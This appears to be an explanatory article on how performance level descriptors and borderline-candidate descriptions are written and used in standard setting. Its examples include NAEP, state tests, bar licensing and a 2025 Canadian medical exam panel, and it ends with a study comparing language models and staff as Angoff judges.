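| Leave out any skill that the test cannot show | Conducts controlled experiments (on a written test) | Picks out, from a written plan, the condition that should stay the same throughout an experiment |

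Observable verbs matter because two people can agree that a proficient pupil "understands" fractions but expect different evidence of it. The Illinois State Board of Education's checklist, *Guiding Questions for Reviewing Performance Level Descriptors*, directs reviewers to look for observable skills or results, not interpretations of them or guesses about their causes.

A skill described in the same words at two levels can't help a panel decide where one level ends and the next begins. It may still belong in both descriptions, since proficient pupils keep their basic skills, but the drafters need to add something that differs between the levels.

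Readers also attach different frequencies to words such as "some" and "consistently". Replacing these words with numbers does not always help. Perie and colleagues criticise a descriptor that defined Proficient as mastering 60% to 79% of the skills tested, because teachers and parents could not tell from it which skills these were. Another state's descriptors for pupils with significant cognitive disabilities placed a pupil at the "Supported" level if she showed a skill with prompting between 1% and 90% of the time. A child who almost never succeeds and one who nearly always does would both fit. A frequency is useful when the drafters attach it to a particular task under particular conditions and keep the band narrow.

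Drafters still depend on these words. In OSPI's *Math Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors* (2025), from Washington State's education office, pupils at both Level 3 and Level 4 "consistently" demonstrate knowledge and skills, but Level 3 pupils have "proficient" knowledge across a "broad" range of complexity, while Level 4 pupils have "advanced" knowledge with deep understanding across a "full" range. Someone who didn't already know what proficient work looked like could not learn it from this wording.

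The rule against including untestable skills protects the cut score. If a profile for a written science test includes running an experiment, no question tests that skill, so panellists must either ignore it or let it raise their general impression of the pupil, and they may not all do the same.

### Narrowing to the threshold, reviewing and revising

The range descriptor covers a whole level, so somebody has to narrow it to describe a pupil who only just reaches that level. In 1982 Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky listed this among the five essential steps of any standard-setting study and gave the job to the judges, who were to describe a borderline examinee in their own words. Other programmes write the description in advance. In the Idaho State Board of Education's *ISAT Achievement Level Descriptors* (2017), each threshold descriptor begins with a phrase such as "The student who just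 enters Level 2 should be able to", so the panel knows which pupil to imagine. But the first skill listed for grade 3 reading is to use "some" details from a text to "partially" support an answer, and panellists have to decide for themselves how much support that is.

Narrowing is hard because a pupil just above a cut score is almost the same as a pupil just below it. Michaels and colleagues illustrate this with a scale on which Proficient starts at 212. All Proficient pupils have the skills needed for questions at or below 212. The best Basic pupils have nearly all of these skills too, so only the questions at the cut score separate the two groups. A pupil in the middle of Proficient, at 236, has many skills that a pupil at 212 lacks. Drafters who describe the middle pupil by mistake will write a longer and more impressive list, which can easily look like a better descriptor.

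Reviewers then check the drafts. Michaels and colleagues, writing about reporting descriptors, want independent experts to compare the language across grades and subjects, and an outside expert to check that skills build up in a sensible order. The Illinois checklist also covers whether the levels are distinct and measurable and whether parents can understand the terms. It warns against too little detail and also against too much, which can make expectations needlessly complex or severe. For NAEP, the public and a committee of the governing board review the draft, and the board adopts the final version.

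The last step comes after the authority has approved the cut score. Specialists dispute how far drafters should then change the text, but Michaels and colleagues recommend revising the range descriptors to fit the cut score and writing the reporting descriptors from pupils' results. They suggest using four to six experts for each grade and subject. A common technique is item mapping, in which the experts order the test questions by difficulty, identify those within each level, and summarise the skills those questions require.

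As in the Bookmark method, the organisers have to choose what chance of a correct answer counts as mastery, called the response probability. In the Rasch model, a pupil has a 67% chance of answering a question correctly if her ability is about 0.71 units above the question's difficulty, and a 74% chance if the gap is about 1.05 units. A pupil with an ability of 0.8 therefore counts as able to answer a question of difficulty 0 with a 67% threshold but not with a 74% one. NAEP has used 67% when its panels set levels. On its published maps, it has used 74% for multiple-choice questions, to allow for guessing, and 65% for questions that need a written answer.

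Drafters can also add a few real questions to show what a level means. Perie mentions a rule that at least 65% of the pupils in the level must answer an example question correctly, and that this share must be at least 35 percentage points higher than in the level below. The rule picks out questions that separate the levels sharply, but such questions may be rare. If every pupil in a level had the same ability, the Rasch model implies that no question could meet the rule unless the two levels were at least about 1.5 logits apart. A programme with many narrow levels would therefore have few or no examples to offer.

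### A threshold descriptor for grade 4 mathematics

NAEP's grade 4 mathematics descriptors show how much a full descriptor can differ from a description of the threshold. The Basic level begins at a score of 214, Proficient at 249 and Advanced at 282. According to the Proficient descriptor, pupils should use whole numbers to estimate, compute and decide whether results are reasonable. They should have a conceptual understanding of fractions and decimals, solve real-world problems, and use calculators, rulers and geometric shapes appropriately. They should also organise their written solutions and explain how they reached them.

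Judging whether an answer is reasonable and explaining a solution do separate Proficient from Basic. Basic pupils need only do simple computations, and their written answers will often be minimal, without supporting information.

The text states an expectation, however, since every part of it depends on the word "should". Michaels and colleagues conclude that the descriptors are "high level policy statements" and don't summarise what pupils can do at the cut score. When they wrote, the board had not revised the grade 4 text since 1993. The text also applies to every pupil from 249 to 281, so a panellist who had to picture the pupil at 249 would learn from it what the level demands in general, but not which of these things that pupil does well, does only in easy cases or cannot yet do. Even specialists were unsure how to read it. When a member of the board's staff consulted standard-setting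 experts in 2017, they wanted the board to revisit, among other points, whether its descriptors referred to the full level or to performance at the borderline.

The draft below illustrates what a threshold descriptor could add. It is not a NAEP text, and its claims about pupils are guesses that test results would have to confirm.

*Illustrative draft.* A fourth-grader who has only just reached Proficient should be able to do each of these in at least two out of three attempts:

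- Multiply a two-digit number by a one-digit number, and reject a result of the wrong size. Shown 48 × 5 = 2,400, she says that the answer must be near 250.
- Put two fractions in order when they have the same denominator, such as 3/8 and 5/8, or when she has a number line to use.
- Solve a two-step word problem that includes one number she doesn't need, and write down both steps in order.
- Measure a line with a ruler that starts at its end.

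She will usually fail, succeeding in fewer than one out of three attempts, when she has to:

- Put 3/8 and 2/5 in order without a diagram.
- Solve a problem of a kind that she has not met in class.
- Explain why a method works as well as how she used it.

Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in another.

Each skill in the first list corresponds to a phrase in the official descriptor, but the draft ties it to a task and often to a condition, such as having a number line. A panellist can compare these tasks with a test question and estimate how likely the pupil is to answer it correctly. The second list sets the upper limit. Its last two items come from NAEP's Advanced level, where pupils should solve nonroutine problems and explain why as well as how. The item about fractions is more useful to the panel because it falls within Proficient and separates the pupil at 249 from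 a stronger pupil in the same level.

Perie notes that readers who see a separate statement for every skill may assume that pupils must meet all of them, so the draft has to state that strengths can make up for weaknesses.

The draft is also specific enough to be tested. NAEP's statisticians could take questions like those in the first list and find the score at which pupils answer two-thirds of them correctly. If that score were 265 for the fraction questions, the draft would describe a pupil well inside the level, and the drafters would need easier fraction tasks for the pupil at 249. The official sentence about having a conceptual understanding of fractions can't be tested this way, because it doesn't specify which questions a proficient pupil should be able to answer.

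## Disputes over what descriptors should say and who decides

If the fraction questions in the draft grade 4 descriptor did turn out to belong at a score of 265, not 249, the drafters could rewrite the descriptor, treating the cut score as fixed and the descriptor as a report on it. Or the governing board could keep the descriptor and raise the cut score to 265, treating the descriptor as the standard. Specialists have argued for decades about which should change. They also disagree about whether descriptors should state expectations or results, what to call the levels, and who has the right to define them.

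### Whether the description or the cut score comes first

Perie thinks the description must come first. For her, a descriptor states a policy on what pupils must know, and the questions and the cut score implement that policy. If drafters wait for a cut score, the policy depends on which questions were on the form that the panel judged. Perie (2009), in *PLDs*, a talk on descriptors, accepted the opposite order for some tests but not for those that hold people to account. An authority that requires pupils, teachers and schools to reach a level should be able to describe that level and then find the score that matches. Teachers also benefit from having the descriptor early, since they can't prepare pupils for an unwritten standard.

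The measurement specialists Lewis and Green took the other side in 1997. According to Michaels and colleagues, they argued that drafters should write descriptors after the authority has set the cut scores, so that the text reflects skills pupils have shown on the test. Lewis had helped develop the Bookmark method, and Perie reports that in its original form, drafters wrote the descriptors after the panel had placed its bookmarks. NAEP had already taken this approach from 1984, when its drafters chose points on its scale and described the kinds of question that pupils above each point were more likely to answer than pupils below it.

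A parent reads a descriptor as a statement about her child, which is the clearest reason to write it after the test. A committee that writes it before any child has taken the test is only guessing. The panel still has guidance, because supporters of writing afterwards, such as Lewis and Green, kept the general policy descriptors and delayed only the detailed text.

In 2005 Mercado and Egan found that descriptors written before standard setting did not match descriptors based on the resulting cut scores. This is a problem for both camps, because an authority that publishes only the early descriptors may misinform parents, while one that writes only the late ones has nothing detailed to show the panel as it sets the cut scores. As a compromise, Mercado and Egan proposed that a statement of what pupils should be able to do guide the panel, and that drafters then adjust it to fit what pupils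 at each level can do.

The compromise works well if the adjustment is small. If it is large, the authority has changed what it expects of pupils by editing a paragraph, which critics call moving the bar. AI developers are open to the same charge when they revise a capability threshold after testing a model. Michaels and colleagues therefore want the organisers to compare the two texts and treat a difference as a problem with the validity of the levels. This does not settle how large a difference should make the authority reconsider the cut score. In the fraction example, the gap is 16 points in a level 33 points wide, which seems too much to fix by rewording.

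A description written afterwards also becomes outdated as the questions change, so Crane and Winter suggested in 2006 that drafters update it when new results come in. Michaels and colleagues doubt this is ideal, because readers may not understand why the description of a level keeps changing.

### The 1996 science levels

The 1996 NAEP science test produced an extreme version of the mismatch. It followed a new framework and included hands-on experiments, and pupils spent up to 80% of their time answering questions in their own words. ACT, the testing company that ran standard setting for the governing board, assembled about 20 panellists for each of grades 4, 8 and 12. About 55% were teachers, 15% other educators and 30% members of the public, according to NCES, the federal statistics agency that administers NAEP. The panellists used a version of the Angoff method, imagining one pupil at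 the lower edge of each level.

The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999), part of an evaluation that Congress had requested, reports that the panels' cut scores put very few pupils at Proficient and almost none at Advanced, but an unusually large share of fourth-graders at Basic or above. The grade 8 panellists said they were not confident that they shared one idea of performance at each level, the first time a NAEP panel had complained about its own results. ACT brought them back and they lowered their cut scores, but some across the three grades still looked too high and others too low.

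The evaluators suspected that the rating task itself raised the top cut score. A pupil who only just reaches Advanced gets most questions right, and panellists tend to round high probabilities upwards. If they round 0.95 to 1 on each of 100 questions, the cut score rises from 95 to 100, which hardly anybody reaches.

In February 1997 a committee of the governing board recommended resetting seven of the nine cut scores. It relied on its own judgment of what was reasonable, after looking at an international science test, Advanced Placement exams (college-level tests for school pupils) and NAEP results in other subjects. As many as 40 of roughly 190 questions in a grade moved from one level to another, so a skill that was Proficient under the panel's cut scores could now be Advanced.

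The panel's descriptors therefore did not fit the new cut scores, and in April the board's staff asked science educators who had worked on the test to write new ones. The educators studied the questions at those scores and declined, because they judged that descriptors based on them would contradict the board's own policy definitions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The board's executive committee postponed the levels, and the government published the science results without them.

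Lawton (1997), in *NAEP Assigns No Grades on Science Exam*, reported that board member Michael Guerra said it was better to get the levels right than to get them quickly, and that former member Chester Finn compared the report to a thermometer with a column of mercury but no scale.

In June a second group of science educators looked at pupils' answers to all the questions that fell within each new level and described the skills they found. The National Assessment Governing Board approved this text in August and published it in October. Under the new levels, 29% of pupils in grades 4 and 8 and 21% in grade 12 were at or above Proficient. The board's *1996 Science Performance Standards* said that some of the panel's levels had failed the board's "criterion of reasonableness". It also warned readers not to compare the new descriptors with those for other subjects, which stated what pupils should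 know.

The board had good reasons to intervene. The law made it responsible for the levels, some of the panellists distrusted their own work, and the evaluators agreed that the panel's results were not believable. But the board did not explain how it had judged what was reasonable or decided how far to move each cut score, so nobody else could repeat the process. The April group's refusal is harder to answer, because people who knew the test well had concluded that work at the new cut scores did not fit the names and definitions attached to it. The June group recorded little sign of such a conflict, but its task was to summarise what pupils had done, and an accurate summary can't show that the performance deserves to be called Proficient.

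In 1997 the board chose cut scores that gave plausible percentages of pupils, and the descriptors were written afterwards. Neither side in the dispute over when to write descriptors would recommend this procedure. Perie wants the authority to look for the score that matches a description, and Lewis and Green's panel would still choose the score by judging questions.

NAEP has since moved towards Perie's position. *A History of NAEP Achievement Levels* (Bourque, 2009) traces the changes, which took place while Bourque was the board's assistant director for psychometrics. In 1990 the panel had only the general policy definitions, and drafters wrote the descriptors afterwards. In 1992 the panellists wrote them during standard setting. The board concluded that it was backwards to set cut scores and then describe them, so from 1994 the committees that plan each test drafted preliminary descriptors,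 which panellists refined. Since 1998, separate content experts have finished the descriptors before the panel meets, and panellists must accept them as written.

Bourque adds an argument for this order that applies to any long-running test. NAEP's descriptors come from its frameworks, which the board reviews about every ten years, while some of the questions change every two or four years. Descriptors based on the framework therefore last longer than descriptors based on the questions. Federal guidance under No Child Left Behind likewise required states to write descriptors for their tests before standard setting and to use them in it. Perie found that some states still waited to write the full text until the cut scores were set.

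The 1996 science levels stayed in use until 2009, when, as NCES records, a new framework brought new descriptors and cut scores.

### Expectations or results

NAEP's descriptors usually say what pupils at a level "should" be able to do, but the 1996 science descriptors said what they "know and can do". The evaluators thought the press and the public could easily miss this change. The claim that Proficient pupils can design an experiment may be false, but no test result can refute the statement that they should be able to, because that is a judgement about what is good enough.

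Those who prefer "should" can point to the science results. Michael Nettles, another board member, told reporters that pupils seemed to have some grasp of basic facts but did disappointingly when asked to design an experiment, apply knowledge to a new situation or explain their reasoning clearly. A descriptor drawn from pupils' answers would tend to leave out such skills, although science teachers might consider them the most important. It would describe a level without giving any reason to think the level is high enough.

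The argument for "can" rests on how people read the descriptors. When a newspaper reports that 29% of pupils are Proficient and quotes the descriptor, readers will assume that 29% have the skills it lists. Bourque's own history likewise describes NAEP's descriptors as an account of what pupils in each level "know and can do", although the grade 12 mathematics text reproduced a page earlier uses "should" throughout. Michaels and colleagues expect "can" statements to be more useful to most readers. State officials, for instance, could use them to see whether their own results differ from NAEP's because the two tests cover different things.

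The National Research Council's committee, reviewing earlier evaluations of NAEP, reported a mismatch between what the descriptors attributed to pupils in a score range and what those pupils had done on the test. Part of the reason is that pupils can make up for weakness in one topic with strength in another. A fourth-grader who reaches 249, the Proficient cut score, mainly through geometry may do badly on fractions, and a flat statement that Proficient pupils can order fractions would then be wrong about her.

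What "can" means in a descriptor depends on the response probability the drafters choose and on which pupil in the level they have in mind. Suppose the Proficient level runs from an ability of 0.8 to 2.0 on the Rasch scale, and a question has a difficulty of 0.6. Under the Rasch model, a pupil just entering the level has about a 55% chance of answering correctly, one in the middle 69% and one at the top 80%. If the drafters require a 67% chance, they can truthfully write that a typical Proficient pupil can answer the question, but not that every Proficient pupil can. The minimally competent candidate is the pupil just entering the level, so a "can" statement about the typical pupil would overstate what every passing candidate can do.

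NAEP now publishes descriptors of what pupils should be able to do and of what they can do. A 2017 review by the National Academies, a body that advises the American government on science, asked for checks that the descriptors matched pupils' knowledge and skills. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Achievement Level Descriptor Review Study Executive Summary* (2022) says that the board responded in November 2018 with a policy calling for new descriptions of what pupils can do. The testing company Pearson then developed them for reading and mathematics. The board's *Math and Reading Reporting ALDs for Board Action* (2022) says that they set out what pupils within each level "can likely do". The older "should" descriptors remain in the frameworks, where they guide question writers.

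Keeping both texts separates expectations from evidence, which the 1996 report did not do. It also leaves two descriptions of Proficient in use. If they come to differ, readers will need to know which one the cut score was meant to represent.

### What a level's name conveys

Many readers never read the descriptor. In a study of newspaper coverage of two NAEP tests from the mid-1990s, Barron and Koretz found that the most common statistic was the percentage of pupils reaching Proficient. Readers therefore infer much of a level's meaning from its name, and a badly chosen name can mislead them even when the descriptor is carefully written.

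Besides normative and moving terms, Beck's list of names to avoid included vague or contradictory phrases such as "reasonable mastery" and words from outside education such as "apprentice". He also objected to sets that mix different kinds of word, such as "Outstanding, Pass, Warning". "Outstanding" is praise, "Pass" is a decision and "Warning" is a caution, so the three words don't mark points on one scale.

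Before adopting its levels in 1990, NAEP's governing board considered plain numbers and a set of names modelled on craft ranks, "novice, journeyman, highly competent, and expert", which the National Academy of Education had suggested. Bourque says the board rejected these because it wanted names that corresponded to the content of each level and would make the results easier to use. That reason is fair, because readers who haven't seen the descriptors can't interpret "forty per cent of pupils reached Level 3", while "proficient" seems meaningful at once.

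The word "proficient" means different things to different readers. Perie quotes a dictionary that defines the noun as an expert. She also compares two states' definitions. One required "solid academic performance" on challenging subject matter, while the other required only partial success with challenging content and accepted inconsistent performance. A headline comparing the share of proficient pupils in the two states would compare different things, and Perie considers such comparisons meaningless. She raises the possibility of a common policy definition, to which each state would add its own content.

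Critics have made a similar complaint about NAEP. THE Journal's *NAEP Setting Bar Too High* (2018) covers a report which argued that the governing board misuses "proficient", because many people assume the term means performing at grade level and it does not. The board itself had encouraged that assumption in its 1997 science report, where the chairman's foreword described Proficient as "solid grade-level performance". In more recent documents the board writes "NAEP Proficient", which at least signals that the term has a special meaning in this programme.

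Names might mislead panellists as well as the public. A panellist who thinks of a proficient person as an expert may picture a stronger borderline pupil than the descriptor implies and raise her estimates accordingly. *Connotations of Performance Level Categories Used in High Stakes Testing*, Burt's 2004 doctoral thesis, used an online survey to study the associations these names carry, and she returned to the subject in 2010 with her supervisor, Laura Stapleton. A survey can show whether people attach different meanings to the names, but to show that a name moves a cut score, organisers would have to give two similar panels the same questions and descriptors under different names and compare the results. If the cut scores differed, there would be a strong case for neutral labels, at least while the panel is working. The authority could still add words for the public afterwards.

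### Who may define minimum competence

Some disagreements about descriptors are about whose judgement should count. Bourque recalls that when NAEP's governing board began setting levels, it was not obvious that the board should be the one to do it. By 1992 the board had decided to write the policy definitions itself, leave the detailed descriptors to others, and keep the final decision on descriptors, cut scores and example questions.

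This arrangement separates the value question of how much is good enough from factual questions about what a subject involves and what pupils can do. The board has a legal claim to decide what is good enough but no special authority over the facts. Its first policy definitions, from 1990, overstepped by saying that Proficient pupils were "well prepared for the next level of schooling" and that Advanced twelfth-graders would be ready for rigorous college courses. Evaluators replied that a survey taken at one point in time could not support such predictions, and the board removed them in 1993.

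Standards also depend on who sets them. On the 1996 science panels, members of the public set stricter standards than teachers and other educators, although the groups had differed little in earlier subjects. The National Research Council's committee did not conclude that either group was right, but sketched a process in which educators and policymakers would set standards together, using evidence about how pupils perform on other tests.

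Licensing raises the same problem with higher stakes. A state that licenses lawyers needs a description of the minimally competent lawyer, and researchers have drawn one up in two ways. One is a job analysis by survey, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners, the body that writes the licensing tests most American states use, carried out in 2019. Nearly 15,000 lawyers rated long lists of tasks, areas of knowledge and skills on such things as how often newly licensed lawyers do each task and how critical it is.

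*Building a Better Bar* (2020), by Deborah Merritt and Logan Cornett, started from focus groups instead of a list. Merritt and Cornett held 50 groups with about 200 people, most of them new lawyers and the rest supervisors, and asked what new lawyers do and need to know. From the transcripts they drew twelve "building blocks" of minimum competence. Some, such as identifying legal issues and interpreting legal materials, are familiar from law examinations. Others include dealing with clients, managing a workload and coping with the stress of practice. Merritt and Cornett also concluded that new lawyers need to understand basic concepts in many subjects more than they need to memorize detailed rules, which they can look up. On this view, a closed-book examination tests something competent lawyers seldom have to do.

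The survey is large enough to cover many kinds of practice, its ratings can justify the weight given to each topic, and outsiders can check its figures. But respondents mostly rate what the organisers thought to list, and they report what newcomers usually do, which describes the typical new lawyer better than the one who should only just get a licence. The focus groups let participants raise matters that weren't on any list and explain how they used their knowledge, but 200 people can't represent a whole profession, and someone has to decide which of their remarks amount to a requirement. Both projects drew on lawyers, although the licence exists to protect clients.

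The two descriptions also affect the examination differently. A written test can't show whether a candidate deals well with clients. If minimum competence includes that skill, the state must either assess it another way, such as through supervised practice, or admit that a pass certifies only part of what the public needs. If the description includes only what a written test can measure, the test will match it closely but the licence will certify less. Lawyers' testimony can inform the choice between the descriptions but can't settle it. In most states the supreme court makes that choice, since it controls admission to the profession.

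The Illinois State Board of Education (ISBE) asked the public to comment, by short survey or email, on draft policy definitions that named and defined a single set of performance levels for its state tests. Educators were to start from these definitions when writing the detailed descriptors, and ISBE planned to use them to judge whether the finished descriptors were clear and suitably demanding.

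Consulting at this stage lets people comment on how much the state should expect while the standard is still open, and they don't need to understand test statistics to do so. However, the people who care enough to answer an open survey may not resemble the state's parents. The public also sees the most general wording, which strict and lenient respondents may both approve, so their disagreement may not show until a panel has to choose a cut score. A parent can say in the survey that "proficient" should mean "ready for the next grade", but finding the score at which pupils are ready requires following them into that grade and seeing how they do.

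## Whether panellists share one picture of the borderline candidate

The cut score depends on how each panellist interprets the description of the borderline candidate. Nichols, Twing and colleagues (2010), in *Standard-setting methods as measurement processes*, argue that standard setting measures the panellists' own representation of performance at the threshold. If they are right, averaging a panel's judgements makes sense only when the panellists have roughly the same candidate in mind.

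Panellists who set the same cut score may still picture different borderline candidates. One physician may imagine a graduate who knows a great deal but reasons slowly, another may imagine a quick graduate with gaps in knowledge, and both may arrive at 60%. Two others may imagine the same graduate but set different cut scores because one of them misjudges how hard the questions are.

### The Canadian exercise of July 2025

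The Medical Council of Canada examines medical students at the end of their degree, before they enter supervised practice. In April 2025 it shortened this examination to 230 multiple-choice questions and dropped a part built around clinical cases, so it decided to review the pass mark. Its *Technical report on the 2025 standard-setting exercise for the MCCQE Part I* (2025) documents how a panel of 23 physicians reviewed the mark using a description of the minimally competent candidate.

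The Council's medical education adviser and two members of its Exam Oversight Committee drafted the four-sentence description, and the committee approved it. The candidate who gets the minimum passing score "can be entrusted to provide safe patient care". She has the minimum foundational knowledge, and enough clinical reasoning and professionalism, to manage common problems reasonably and to identify life-threatening situations. She knows the limits of her knowledge and how to get urgent help. She is ready to start the next stage of her training under supervision.

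This description names the setting and refers to work with patients, so a supervisor could compare a real graduate with it. But "minimum", "sufficient" and "reasonably" don't specify a level, and the description doesn't indicate what the candidate would get wrong, so a strict physician and a lenient one could both accept all of it. In that respect it is closer to a policy descriptor than to a threshold descriptor.

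On the first day, after the physicians had tried 50 sample questions, the adviser led a discussion of about 45 minutes on what a minimally competent candidate can do, what she finds difficult, and what distinguishes her from an incompetent one. The discussion continued until everyone was satisfied that they shared an understanding. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 23 recalled being very clear about the description at that point, 6 clear and 2 somewhat clear.

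The next day the physicians divided into two matched subpanels in separate rooms, with printed copies of the description. Each physician applied the Bookmark method to 210 questions, with a 67% chance of a correct answer as the criterion. Staff converted each bookmark into an ability on the Rasch scale, took the median in each room and averaged the two medians. The physicians then saw and discussed the results and judged the questions again.

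| Round and subpanel | Median cut score | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, subpanel 1 | 0.70 | −0.33 | 1.72 | 0.53 |
| Round 1, subpanel 2 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 1.45 | 0.47 |
| Round 2, subpanel 1 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Round 2, subpanel 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.16 |

The physicians disagreed widely in round 1. On a question of difficulty 0, a candidate with an ability of −0.33 has a 42% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 1.72 has an 85% chance. The Council's reporting scale implies that the standard deviation of the candidates' scores is about half a unit, so the physicians in the first room differed over the borderline candidate about as much as the candidates differed from one another. By the same rough conversion, the most lenient bookmark would have failed almost nobody and the strictest around nine candidates in ten.

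### Why the cut scores converged

The panel's cut score rose from 0.58 in round 1 to 0.74 in round 2, and the committee approved 0.74 unanimously. Of the 2,734 Canadian graduates who took the examination for the first time that April, 3.7% would fail at 0.58 and 8.3% at 0.74, or about 126 more people. Nearly all of the rise came from the second room, where the median went up by 0.30, compared with 0.01 in the first room.

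The description was the same in both rounds, so it can't by itself explain the change. Between rounds, the physicians learned each room's median, the failure rate their first cut score implied, and the failure rates of 5.7% to 6.9% among first-time Canadian candidates in the previous three years. They discussed these figures in their own rooms and then together.

The Council's explanation is that the first round and its discussion gave the physicians a more unified idea of the cut score and showed them why they needed a shared definition. But a physician who learns that her bookmark is far above everyone else's can also move it without changing her idea of the graduate. The failure rates may have had a similar effect. In round 1, the lowest failure rate the physicians said they would accept averaged 6%, but their bookmarks implied 3.7%, so they had a reason to raise the cut score whatever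 candidate they imagined. Some may also have learned the method better. Of the 22 who rated their understanding of it, 16 rated it very good in round 1 and 20 in round 2.

The physicians received the discussion, the medians and the failure rates together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The Council also took the overlapping 95% confidence intervals of the two subpanels' final cut scores as evidence that other panels would reach a similar result, but by then the subpanels had seen each other's results. Round 1 is a fairer test of whether separate groups agree. The medians in that round differed by 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.26, which is compatible with either agreement or a substantial difference between the subpanels.

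The survey asked what had influenced the physicians' bookmarks on the second day and let them choose several answers. Of 22 respondents, 16 chose their own perception of how difficult the questions were, 15 the description of the minimally competent candidate, 13 their experience with candidates, 13 the discussions, and 11 the failure rates. Seven physicians didn't count the description as an influence, although they had it in print and the staff had reminded them to use it. Only 5 chose other panellists' bookmarks, yet the standard deviation in each room had fallen by about two-thirds or more.

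These answers don't show how strong each influence was. Katz (2019), in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, also cautions that people can report only the mental steps they are aware of. A physician who moved towards the group without noticing would have had no reason to report it.

*Recommending a Passing Score on the National Assessment Collaboration (NAC) Examination* (Hambleton and De Champlain, 2013) describes an earlier Canadian exercise with a similar result. Two panels of nine physicians applied the Angoff method to 22 questions, and their first cut scores were 50.17% and 55.26%. After they discussed their estimates and saw how many real candidates had answered each question correctly, the cut scores were 51.06% and 53.20%. The gap had shrunk by more than half, again without any change to the written description.

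### What panellists have in mind

In Impara and Plake's *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), which Chapman cites, schoolteachers predicted their borderline pupils' answers badly even though they knew the pupils. Their estimates for all 724 of their pupils were more accurate, though still not very accurate. Disagreement among panellists may therefore not be due simply to unfamiliarity with the candidates.

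The questions were the same in both cases, so the borderline group itself seems to have added difficulty. Part of the difference could still be chance, because smaller groups give less stable results.

Other researchers have asked panellists to describe the candidate. In *A Qualitative Examination of Teachers' Conception of the Just Competent Examinee* (Giraud, Impara and Plake, 2000), separate panels of 22 fourth-grade teachers and 20 ninth-grade teachers described the pupil they had imagined while setting a cut score by the Angoff method. The descriptions reflected the organisers' definitions and training, and the researchers thought the teachers might also have some common notion of the just competent pupil. *Teachers' Conceptions of the Target Examinee in Angoff Standard Setting* (Giraud, Impara and Plake, 2005) likewise found that descriptions were similar across subjects and grades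 and reflected the organisers' definitions.

This is the best evidence that a panel can come to share a description, but the teachers may only have repeated what they had just heard. Giraud and colleagues recognised the problem in 2000 and recommended asking teachers both before and after the workshop. The descriptions were also similar across grades. A description that fits a barely proficient nine-year-old and a barely proficient fifteen-year-old equally well can't contain much about what either knows, so two teachers could agree on it and still expect very different scores.

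Skorupski and Hambleton (2005), in *What are panelists thinking when they participate in standard-setting studies?*, gave panellists questionnaires at set points in the process. According to Katz's review of this research, they reported that panellists' understanding of the level descriptions and confidence in their own judgements changed as the meeting went on. A panellist whose understanding changes between the first questions and the last has not rated them all with the same picture in mind, even if she finishes with a clear one.

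Katz also reviews several studies that relied on focus groups. Hein and Skaggs reported in 2009 and 2010 that panellists had trouble with the wording of the descriptors and with imagining a group of barely qualified pupils. Ferdous and Plake sorted panellists by how strict their cut scores were. All reported paying attention to the descriptors, but only those with the lowest cut scores also reported thinking about the requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act. Panellists can therefore read a descriptor carefully and still add considerations that its drafters did not intend.

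Abdel Ra'oof, Elaraby and Abdelgawad (2020), in *Developing a Model for Identification of the Borderline Group*, interviewed 12 clinical examiners at an Egyptian university for about half an hour each. All of them found it hard to rank students as competent, borderline or incompetent because they had no clear criteria. The interviewers defined a borderline student as one with fair performance who might pass on one day and fail on another, and who will not harm patients. Given this definition, the examiners described someone with good background knowledge who seldom misses obvious signs and completes 60% to 70% of the required steps, but overlooks some of the patient's concerns.

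They were less consistent about the student's character, describing the borderline student as organised but also careless, and as slow and hesitant but also keen to finish quickly. The interviewers also cite research in which some judges defined the borderline by knowledge and reasoning, others by safe practice, and others by a student's tendency to panic in examinations. Panic would be a poor basis for a cut score, since a student who is nervous in examinations may be competent at work.

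### Agreement on the total but not on the questions

Panellists can disagree a good deal even when their average is stable. *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method* (Bourque, Skinner and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 49 physicians who rated 203 questions for a Canadian examination in internal medicine. The physicians had a 20-minute presentation and 15 minutes' discussion of the minimally competent candidate. They then sorted the questions by difficulty and relevance, as Ebel's method requires, but the candidate's expected success rates came from a published table.

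Agreement between judges, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.10 for difficulty and 0.11 for relevance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means complete agreement. Yet the average cut score was 61.4 for general internists and 61.7 for other specialists, because the differences between individuals largely cancelled out over so many judges and questions. The table also pulled the results together by allowing only values from 30% to 80%.

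Some of this disagreement was not about the candidate. The physicians rated the questions and the expected scores came from the table, so two physicians who pictured the same candidate could still have disagreed about whether a question was easy. The researchers suspected that the short training had made the disagreement worse.

The Rasch model can be used to check whether a panellist keeps the same candidate in mind from question to question. If she estimates a probability p of a correct answer to a question of difficulty β, the model implies a candidate with an ability of β + ln(p/(1 − p)). A panellist who gives 0.80 to a question of difficulty 0 and 0.65 to one of difficulty 1 implies abilities of about 1.4 and 1.6, which are close. If she gives the harder question 0.40 instead, the implied abilities are about 1.4 and 0.6, so either she has changed candidates or she has misjudged a question.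 *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* applies a fuller version of this calculation, which allows for guessing, to the estimates of eight medical academics.

Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) note in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* that researchers have rarely published evidence of this kind for the Bookmark method, which the Canadian panel used in 2025. A bookmark gives only one figure for each panellist, so the organisers have nothing to compare it with unless they ask for a second bookmark in a different set of questions. In principle, if a panellist has a fixed candidate in mind, their bookmarks in an easy set and a hard set should correspond to the same ability.

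### Language models as panellists

Language models offer a different test, because researchers can give several of them the same instructions and ask each one what candidate it assumed. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten staff members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates with five models on a 120-question examination. The staff had two hours of training, and the models received the training slides. Both groups received the students' grade averages and the correct answers. No staff member or model discussed individual questions or saw another's estimates.

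Ten human judges worked from a largely circular definition of the borderline candidate. It described a student who studies for an average amount of time, knows enough for a borderline pass and struggles to score above the cut score. The judges' cut scores ranged from 59% to 81%, or from 71 to 97 questions out of 120.

The models' cut scores were much closer together than the staff's, ranging from 66% to 72%. The averages were almost identical, at 68.9% for the models and 69.1% for the staff, and either would have passed 52 of the 73 students. Kassab and colleagues conclude that models could assist a panel under expert oversight.

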